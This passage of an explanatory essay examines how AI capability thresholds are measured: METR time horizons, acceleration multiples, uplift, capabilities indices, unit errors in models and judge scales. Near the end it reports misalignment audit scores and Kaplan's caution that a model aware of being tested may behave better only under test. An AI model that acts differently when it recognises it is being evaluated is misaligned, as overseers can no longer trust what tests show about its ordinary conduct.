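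The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, with $b$ at about 0.58, and the other lengths in the table are calculated from it.

| Success rate | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5, in human time |
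|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row mostly shows how unreliable the curve is at its ends. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Because the curve is so shallow, a threshold in hours is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a rule applies to models that can do eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the curve predicts that it would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks. A model with twice that horizon and the same $b$ would complete 60% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 50% for Opus 4.5. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as wide as it was for Opus 4.5, models would pass eight hours at 80% success about a year after passing it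 at 50%.

"50% success" can mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest. METR reports results between these two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model repeatedly would therefore help on the mixed tasks, but not on those it always fails.

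A threshold in hours also depends on whose hours are counted. METR uses the hours of experienced contractors who come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. OpenAI measures its agents on its own research tasks, by the hours of human work each task is likely to need. *Research acceleration* reports that the agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

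Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that charts based on METR's measure badly mislead people about current capabilities, though he allows that they may be correct about the benchmark itself.

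Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in a field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to factors of about three and four. The rest probably reflects the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. A threshold of "eight-hour tasks" could thus mean eight hours for a newcomer on a tidy problem or eight hours for a specialist in the middle of a project, which is a much higher bar.

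A capability measured in hours also depends on how the model works on the task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 sets of questions that they had to answer without written reasoning. The 50% time horizon of models such as GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which a model speeds up a program, and equates a fourfold speed-up with one hour of expert work, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), which is below the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, which is above the 40-hour mark.

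Errors in human completion times affect thresholds more than trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of growth at the current pace. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels in comparisons between models, but a fixed limit of eight hours is still wrong by that factor.

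The tasks have also become too easy to measure some models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Its figure of 27 hours comes from a new, harder set, so the rise from 12 to 27 hours reflects both progress and the change of tasks.

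### Multiples of an earlier pace

"Twice as fast" does not specify what is growing. For a time horizon, it usually means that the doubling time is halved, which raises annual growth by more than the phrase suggests. *METR Time Horizons* converts METR's original estimate, a doubling every seven months, into growth of about 3.3-fold a year. A doubling every three and a half months would give nearly 11-fold growth a year, because the horizon would grow 3.3-fold every six months.

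In November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR published an estimate of the company's rate of progress, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

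KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens by reporting that the company is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This figure is METR's estimate, and it doesn't measure how long each model takes to build or how much research staff do, though a reader could take it to mean either. Anthropic has published figures closer to those two measures, and its figures are much larger.

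| Quantity | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Index points gained per year, after October 2025 | 1.9 | Anthropic's earlier rate |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity with Mythos Preview | About 4 | Working without AI |
| Staff's estimate with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | Working without AI |

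Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, helps explain why. Suppose coding took half of engineers' time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instantaneous, engineers could do only twice as much research, and so would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now write more code for each piece of research, as one would expect when code takes less time to write.

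News outlets have also reported the last row in two ways. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives 12 as the average reported by users of the best internal model, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as a maximum. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because individual gains don't make the whole company faster.

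Better measurements of productivity are hard to get. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI about the value of their work instead of its speed. Respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, and METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR has also run experiments that time software developers with and without AI. In an update on those experiments, METR (2026) reported that the newest data were unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long they had spent on any one task.

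### What an acceleration threshold names

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework contains a threshold of this kind, according to the company's system card for Mythos Preview. The threshold applies to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or one that automates research and so dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic describes a doubling as roughly two years of progress in one.

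The card is unusually clear that this quantity is the speed-up in overall progress that AI itself causes. Doubling the number of researchers or the code each one writes doesn't count, and neither does a faster pace from more computing power. Anthropic isolates AI's effect because the danger it has in mind is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. From the survey result of about 4, it calculated that AI was multiplying overall progress by less than 2, and that doubling it would require productivity gains about ten times as large.

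That calculation allows a rough check on whether 12 and 1.9 can both be right. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, then a fourfold gain multiplies progress by 1.3 and a 12-fold gain by 1.6. So a company whose staff really were 12 times as productive might still be short of the threshold. The formula is only a guess at how productivity and progress are related, but it illustrates how much the gains in each can differ.

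METR's central estimate of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but is very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Whether Anthropic has reached "2×" then depends partly on how strictly the rule is read. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the framework that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable, because the framework offers doubling as an example and METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, but the central estimate doesn't settle the question.

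A rising index reflects the contribution of the models that helped to build the latest one, whereas the threshold concerns how much the latest one will contribute to its successors. In April Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for concluding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, even though the index had already begun to rise faster. METR later disagreed with Anthropic about newer models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

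Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Uplift as a ratio

Evaluators often measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help. A claim that a model "doubles" someone's chances can refer to the success rate or to the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Halving the failure rate can be a very different change, though it sounds similar.

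| Success without the model | Success rate doubled | Odds doubled | Failure rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 90% | Impossible | 95% | 95% |

When success is rare, doubling the success rate and doubling the odds give nearly the same result, so the choice hardly matters in a study where few people succeed unaided. From a baseline of 50%, doubling the rate gives 100%, while doubling the odds gives about 67%. A threshold of "2× uplift" in the success rate can never be reached on a task that more than half of people can do without help, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

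The choice of measure can change which improvement looks larger, as OpenAI's figures for its research agents show. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The longer tasks show the larger improvement in both the success rate (2.7-fold, against 2-fold for the shorter tasks) and the odds of success (3.6-fold against 2.9-fold). But the agents gained slightly more percentage points on the shorter tasks (23 against 22), and their failure rate also fell by a larger proportion there (30% against 25%). If evaluators publish both the earlier and later success rates, readers can calculate any of these comparisons.

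### Points on a capabilities index

No single test covers the whole range of models, because weak models fail all of a hard test and strong ones get everything right on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins many tests into one scale. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. In simplified form, the predicted score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ is

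$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program chooses the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit the known scores. It doesn't need every model to have taken every test, as long as enough of them overlap.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to set them by convention, as with Celsius. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only $C-D$. Doubling them all and halving every $a$ also leaves the predictions unchanged. In a table of scores from Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error, so these two models are apparently the fixed points. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but that percentage is meaningless because it depends on where the zero was put. If Epoch AI had put the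 two models at 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher.

A difference of 5 points is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, not 5 percentage points on any test or a 5% improvement. On a given benchmark, a 5-point gain multiplies the predicted odds of success by the same factor anywhere on the scale. A factor of 2, for example, would raise a score of 5% to 9.5%, 50% to 67% and 90% to 95%. The factor is larger on benchmarks with a larger $a$.

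One can also convert index points into time. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so 5 points now correspond to about four months of progress at the frontier. Naam cites a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon grew threefold a year when the best score rose by 8 points a year, and eightfold a year once it rose by 15. Both conversions are averages across models, and neither shows that a particular model gained a particular skill.

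Small differences in score may not be real. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, but Epoch AI's ranges for them overlap (149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2 and 144.6 to 150.0 for Grok 4). The range for GPT-3.5 is 18 points wide.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which combines public data with benchmarks that are mostly internal. The current calibration covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Only a few models and tests connect the internal data to the public data, so the company warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the card to call its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, though the section heading still uses "ECI". If both scales had the same name, readers could have looked up an AECI score in the public table and ranked Mythos Preview against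 other companies' models.

The company mainly uses AECI to compare slopes (points gained per year). This is sound even though the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because a ratio of two differences is the same whatever numbers the fixed points have. But the ratio still depends on the data. For Mythos Preview it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the line. For the later figure of 1.9, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae adds that Anthropic had published 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's number is higher because it includes models the company has not released.

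The even spacing of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from its formula. A differently shaped curve would keep the models in almost the same order but change the gaps between them, and therefore any claim that progress has sped up. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence in three, including ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Agreement between measures with different scales is better evidence than acceleration in any one of them, although these measures cover some of the same models.

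Hours and index points still have a large advantage over training compute and loss, because they come from tests of what the finished model can do. OpenAI's o3 looks weaker than GPT-4.5 by pretraining loss, but it scores higher on the public index (146.8 against 137.2), as its users would expect. By Kaplan's account, a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would likewise have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, including some that set performance records.

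The drawback of capability thresholds is that they need upkeep, whereas a compute threshold written in 2023 still refers to the same number of operations. Few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models, so Anthropic's margin of error for Mythos Preview was wide, and METR had to replace its tasks to measure beyond 16 hours. A threshold of 160 points keeps its meaning only if whoever refits the index leaves the fixed points unchanged. It would be safer to define that threshold as a score half as far above GPT-5's as GPT-5's is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

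## How language models read quantities and score on scales

Developers often write limits into a language model's instructions in ordinary words. An agent that books deliveries might have the instruction "no parcel over 2 kg" and find a parcel listed at 1,850 g. In conventional software, a programmer writes the conversion once and can test it. The model has to convert the weight and compare it with the limit every time, and it can get either step wrong even when the limit's unit is clear. Models also give scores when they grade other models' work, and those scores depend on the scale in their instructions.

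### The same quantity in different forms

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) measured how often a model's answer changes when a problem differs only in how a quantity is written. A program generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers, then restated each in one or more equivalent forms. It wrote decimals as fractions or percentages, numerals as words, large numbers in scientific notation (8,230 as 8.23 × 10³), and lengths and volumes in a smaller unit (2 m as 200 cm). Including the standard forms, there were 8,600 prompts. The table shows the results for five open-weight systems. Two are the same Qwen model, stored with 4 or 8 bits per weight.

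| System | Standard form | Fraction | Scientific notation | Smaller unit | Right in every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 91.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 99.7% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 84.8% |

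The first and last columns cover all 3,600 problems, and the others cover 1,000 each. Each system gave the same wrong answer in every form on at most 0.3% of problems, so nearly all failures depended on how the problem was written.

Changing the unit hardly affected the Qwen models, but it cut Mistral Small 4's accuracy on the same problems from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers after the change, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. It correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

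Mistral Small 4's errors were concentrated in two kinds of problem. It was right only 44% of the time when multiplying a length and 61% when taking a fraction of a container's capacity, compared with 98% when combining volumes. Half of its replies to the problems with smaller units were 11 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for anything but the answer, so it probably skipped the conversion in many cases. Atta-Duncan cautions that the replies don't show what happens inside the model.

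Whether such an error is dangerous depends on whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 10 metres away from people, and a sensor reports somebody at 330 centimetres. A model that reads this as 330 metres will conclude that the robot is at a safe distance. If the limit were a maximum, the same mistake would make the robot too cautious.

### An error in the scoring

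The scores in the columns for scientific notation would have been much lower under Atta-Duncan's original scoring program. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit but did not specify how to write the number. The program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, the ordinary way to write the same number, so GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% and Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on problems in scientific notation. After Atta-Duncan added a step that rewrote such answers in the accepted form, the scores rose to 98.8% and 99.6%.

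Most of the larger Qwen model's remaining failures were replies that reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. Excluding those replies raises its scores from 90.2% and 88.6% to 98.6% and 99.6%, though it is unknown whether the model would have answered the excluded problems correctly with a higher limit.

A stricter format would not have caught the error with the carpenter's boards, because "3630 meters" already has the form that the prompt asked for. Finding the error requires comparing the answer with the correct quantity.

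Atta-Duncan also tested whether disagreement between forms could warn of errors when the right answer is unknown. The systems answered 120 of the problems in three equivalent forms each, and a program flagged every case in which the three answers were not all the same. It flagged 122 of 1,200 cases, but the answer it selected was right in 121 of them. Rewording the problem without changing its numbers led to only 15 flags. All the unanimous answers were right, but this subset had too few errors to show how well the method would catch them.

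### Comparing a quantity with a limit

Even a model that can convert units may not do so when it compares two quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The greater length, 1.2 m, has the smaller number. They tested five Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, plus two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions.

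The researchers describe how close each comparison is by a margin:

$$M=\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2}+\log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numerals, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. The margin is positive if the quantity on the left is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero in either direction and dropped sharply near zero. Sasaki and colleagues treat margins within 0.2 of zero as close, meaning one quantity is less than about 1.6 times the other. For a limit of 1.2 m, that range runs from 0.76 m to 1.9 m. A threshold is most useful in this range, because a value as large as 5 km is obviously over the limit.

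To find out what the models relied on, the researchers fitted simple formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained for metric lengths.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, which determines the right answer | 69% | 2% |
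| Both lengths, converted to a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| How far apart the numerals are, and how far apart the units are | 71% | 6% |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The crudest formula best predicts the model's choices. When two lengths in different units are close, the larger number always has the smaller unit, so the number and the unit point to opposite answers. The model's choice then depends mostly on which of these cues influences it more, and very little on the actual lengths.

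Such a correlation doesn't prove that the model uses the cues, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a question. They trained a method to find which part of the activations corresponds to the difference between the numerals and which part to the difference between the units. Then they replaced those parts with the matching parts from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

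Suppose the original question is whether 7 m or 3 m is larger. The researchers could take the numeral part from a question about 300 cm and 2 m, where the left numeral is 150 times the right one, and the unit part from a question about 5 m and 8 km, where the right unit is 1,000 times the left one. The unit difference outweighs the numeral difference, so the model should now answer "3 m", the quantity on the right. The model's answers matched such predictions more often than when the researchers swapped parts corresponding to the two lengths in a common unit, or to the four separate numerals and units. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, when the model has just read both quantities in full.

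These interventions are good evidence that the models represent the two differences separately and use both. They are weaker evidence that the models combine them crudely, because the predicted answer came from adding the two differences exactly, as a perfect comparison would. The main evidence for crude rules is the errors and the fitted formulas.

All the models in the experiment answered without written reasoning. A model that first writes "1.2 m = 120 cm" only has to compare two numerals, so the results apply best to quick judgements by small models. They also suggest some simple precautions. Models tended to be less accurate when comparisons mixed metric and imperial units than when they stayed within one system, and full unit names such as "centimeter" tended to work better than abbreviations. Writing a limit in the same unit as the readings would remove the conflict between cues.

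### A change of unit partway through

Models that reason in writing have a different weakness, because a change of unit in an early step can affect everything after it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In one test, they had changed a result in those steps to another unit, such as minutes to seconds, and the new value was usually correct. In a separate test, a step instead contained a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 8. Each test used 100 problems.

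| Model | Original steps | Unit switched | Change, in points | Change after a false calculation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | −33 | −58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | −20 | −25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% | −11 | −56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | −8 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 80% | −7 | −35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% | −7 | −3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 96% | 90% | −6 | −6 |
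| Ministral 8B | 95% | 89% | −6 | −29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 92% | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 95% | −3 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% | −3 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | −2 | +1 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | −1 | −8 |

One problem asks how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows. The planted step gives the total as 9,600 seconds, which equals the correct 160 minutes. GPT-4o mini worked out the 160 minutes itself, but then converted them back to seconds and gave 9,600 as its final answer, which is 60 times too large.

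Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a similar problem despite wrongly rejecting a correct conversion. The planted step gave three hours as 10,800 seconds. The model's response called this figure incorrect, went back to 180 minutes and reached the right answer. Returning to the unit in the question evidently helped.

False calculations reduced the small models' accuracy far more than a change of unit did, but had little effect on most of the large models. Size helped less with unit changes. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, changing the unit reduced accuracy at least as much as the false calculation did. That comparison is suggestive at best, because with 100 problems the paper marks only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini as statistically significant, the latter only at the 90% level.

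These figures also do not describe today's strongest models. The newest systems in the table, such as GPT-5.2, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and neither Atta-Duncan nor Sasaki and colleagues tested a leading commercial model. The experiments show that these errors occur and what they look like, but new measurements are needed to determine how often they occur in current frontier models.

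### When nobody states the unit

Some of the answers marked wrong in the windows experiment may have been correct. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of their questions don't specify a unit for the answer. If a problem asks only "How long will it take?", 9,600 seconds is as good an answer as 160 minutes. But the answer key for each problem is a single whole number with no unit, so a program that compares 9600 with 160 marks the reply wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore includes both answers where the model lost track of the unit and answers where it made a defensible choice of unit.

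Models that handled units well tended to assume that the answer should be in the units of the problem, which usually matched the answer key. This works for school problems, whose writers normally stick to one unit, but it is riskier for a safety limit. Suppose an agent has the instruction "shut down the pump if the temperature exceeds 80", and the sensor reports in Fahrenheit. If the engineer meant Celsius and the agent assumes Fahrenheit, it will shut down the pump at 27 °C. If the engineer meant Fahrenheit and the agent assumes Celsius, the pump will keep running until the temperature reaches 176 °F.

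The agent could also state its assumption and carry on, or ask before doing anything. Stating the assumption lets the engineer correct it, but only if somebody reads the message in time. Asking is safer when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but an agent that asked about every number would be too slow to be useful.

A test with one correct number per question can't measure whether a model notices a missing unit, because a model that replied "In minutes or seconds?" would score the same as one that got the sum wrong. The problems from Atta-Duncan and from Sasaki and colleagues all include units, so high accuracy on them is no evidence that a model would notice a missing one. Cao, Wen and Wang rewarded their models for asking a useful question about an ambiguous image, and developers could in principle use the same approach to train models to ask about units. A fair test would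 need to score asking, stating an assumption and silently assuming as separate outcomes. It would also need to include some questions whose units are clear, so that a model could not do well by always asking.

### Scores from model judges

Developers routinely use one language model to grade the replies of another, on a scale such as 1–5, 1–10 or 0–100, and may discard every reply that scores below a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to a different scale means keeping its relative position between the lowest and highest scores. A 4 on a 1–5 scale is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, so the equivalent is 7.75 on a 1–10 scale and 75 on a 0–100 scale. Multiplying the 4 by the ratio of the maximum scores gives 8 and 80 instead, which are both too high.

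Even the correct conversion between scales assumes that a judge uses every scale in the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 12 graduate students. The models and students all graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six collections, which included toxic language, moral choices, summaries and open-ended conversation. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so they could make equally fine distinctions on each.

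The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one grader is consistently harsher. The table compares the models' average score for each item with the students' average.

| Scale | Agreement | Average gap, as a share of the range | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.56 |
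| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 1.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 11.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0–5 scale is best overall and 0–10 is worst, but they find that the best scale depends on the task. For open-ended conversation, 0–10 gave the highest agreement (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100). For judging how similar two sentences are, 0–100 did best.

The overall ranking of the scales is also uncertain, and a different dozen graders might well have produced a different best scale. Much of the drop in agreement on the 0–10 scale seems to come from the human graders. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six female students it stayed at 0.93. The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, but their agreement with the women fell by only 0.026. Changing a setting that controls the randomness of Gemini's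 replies also moved its agreement on the 0–100 scale between 0.70 and 0.78, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst scales.

There is stronger evidence that judges use the scales differently. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how well they agreed across the three scales. Average agreement was 0.958 for moral choices, so the choice of scale hardly mattered there, but it fell to 0.740 for open-ended conversation. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, reached only 0.479 on open-ended conversation.

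The study did not test cut-offs, but these figures imply that converting a cut-off from one scale to another will often change which replies pass on subjective tasks. Suppose a judge gives the same reply 3.9 on a 0–5 scale and 72 on a 0–100 scale. If the cut-off is three quarters of the range, the reply passes on the first scale, where the cut-off is 3.75, and fails on the second, where it is 75. Replies far from the cut-off would get the same result on both scales, so the problem again mainly affects replies near it.

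A related problem arises when people choose the cut-off and a model applies it. On summaries, the models' scores correlated fairly well with the students', but absolute agreement was much lower, at 0.582 on the 0–5 scale. The models put the summaries in a broadly similar order but gave them different scores. That may be good enough for picking the best of several summaries, but not for applying a rule such as "reject anything below 3", since a 3 from a model doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 from a student. Developers need to set the cut-off separately for each combination of judge, task and scale.

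### High scores and low scores

Readers can also get a score's direction wrong. In responding to OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss, Kaplan cited scores from Anthropic's automated alignment audits as part of the case against limiting pretraining alone. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The scores measure misaligned behaviour, so lower is better, and they improve as the underlying pretrained model gets larger and stronger. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence against a limit that would encourage smaller base models.

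Anyone who mistook the figures for alignment scores, where higher is better, would draw the opposite conclusion, that Haiku 5.5 is the best-behaved of the four and that the scores support limiting pretraining. The numbers alone don't rule out this reading, because neither 3.19 nor 2.67 is obviously a good or bad score. The name "alignment audit" also wrongly suggests that higher is better.

The size of the improvement depends on the scale's end points, which the press accounts leave out. From Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the score falls by 0.52 points, which is 5% of the range on a 0–10 scale and 13% on a 1–5 scale. Fable 5.2 can be called 16% less misaligned only if a score of 0 means no misalignment. If the lowest possible score is 1, the score's distance from that minimum falls by 24%. Kaplan's argument depends only on the order of the models and the direction of the scale, provided the differences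 are larger than the noise in the audits.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same four scores and adds Kaplan's warning that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the results. Fable 5.2 had the lowest score for misalignment and the highest for test awareness. If it behaved better because it recognized the test, part of its lead over Haiku 5.5 would disappear in ordinary use.

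## How evaluators establish the intended unit and scale

Readers can usually tell whether a high audit score is good or bad by looking up the auditors' definition. When a number's definition is missing, incomplete or wrong, evaluators need other methods, each of which catches only some errors.

Suppose a company's safety policy for an AI agent contains the line "incident limit: 0.01", where an incident is an action that damages something outside the agent's task. The agent takes 1,000 actions per task and does 200 tasks a day. The limit allows about 10 incidents in every task if it applies per action, about two a day if it applies per task, and one a century if it applies per year.

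### Tracing the number to its source

An evaluator starts with everything that defines or uses the number: the policy and its drafts, the program that enforces the policy, and the logs that the program reads. The evaluator uses these to list the possible readings of the number, then converts them all to the same unit.

| Reading of "0.01" | Incidents allowed per day | Incidents allowed per year |
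|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per action | 2,000 | 730,000 |
| 0.01% per action | 20 | 7,300 |
| 0.01 per task | 2 | 730 |
| 0.01% per task | 0.02 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 per day | 0.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.01 per year | 0.00003 | 0.01 |

The loosest reading allows 73 million times as many incidents as the strictest.

A policy's text is the best evidence of what its author intended, but it often omits the denominator. Code must use some denominator, though it may not be the one the author intended. An evaluator who read only the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software, for example, would have found a clear but incorrect unit.

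Variable names in code are also an unreliable guide to units. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies the software that flies drones, where a variable called "altitude" may hold metres or centimetres. MAVLink, a common message format, gives distances in metres in over 450 fields and in centimetres in 35. It gives times in microseconds in over 100 fields and in milliseconds in 60.

Sometimes the unit is a convention of the surrounding software. *Understanding Safety Levels in Physical Units Libraries* (2026), an article from the developers of the C++ units library mp-units, gives an example from particle physics. A length of 1.0 means a centimetre in the program ROOT and a millimetre in Geant4, so a detector part copied from ROOT to Geant4 without conversion shrinks tenfold. The same article describes a list of delays in milliseconds that a programmer switches to microseconds. The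 line that adds a delay of 42 still runs, but the delay is now a thousand times shorter. Likewise, if an engineer changes an agent's log to count tasks instead of actions, and each task takes a thousand actions, the incident limit becomes a thousand times stricter even though the number in the policy is still 0.01. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the log counted when the author chose the number.

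This step misses any reading that nobody thinks of, and zero points are easy to forget. In ArduPilot, a popular open-source drone program, Taylor and colleagues found code that treated an obstacle's direction as relative to the drone, although the incoming message could also give it relative to the sensor, so the zero point could be wrong even though the unit was right. Similarly, 0.01 incidents per task could mean 0.01 more than a human worker would cause.

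### Dimensional analysis

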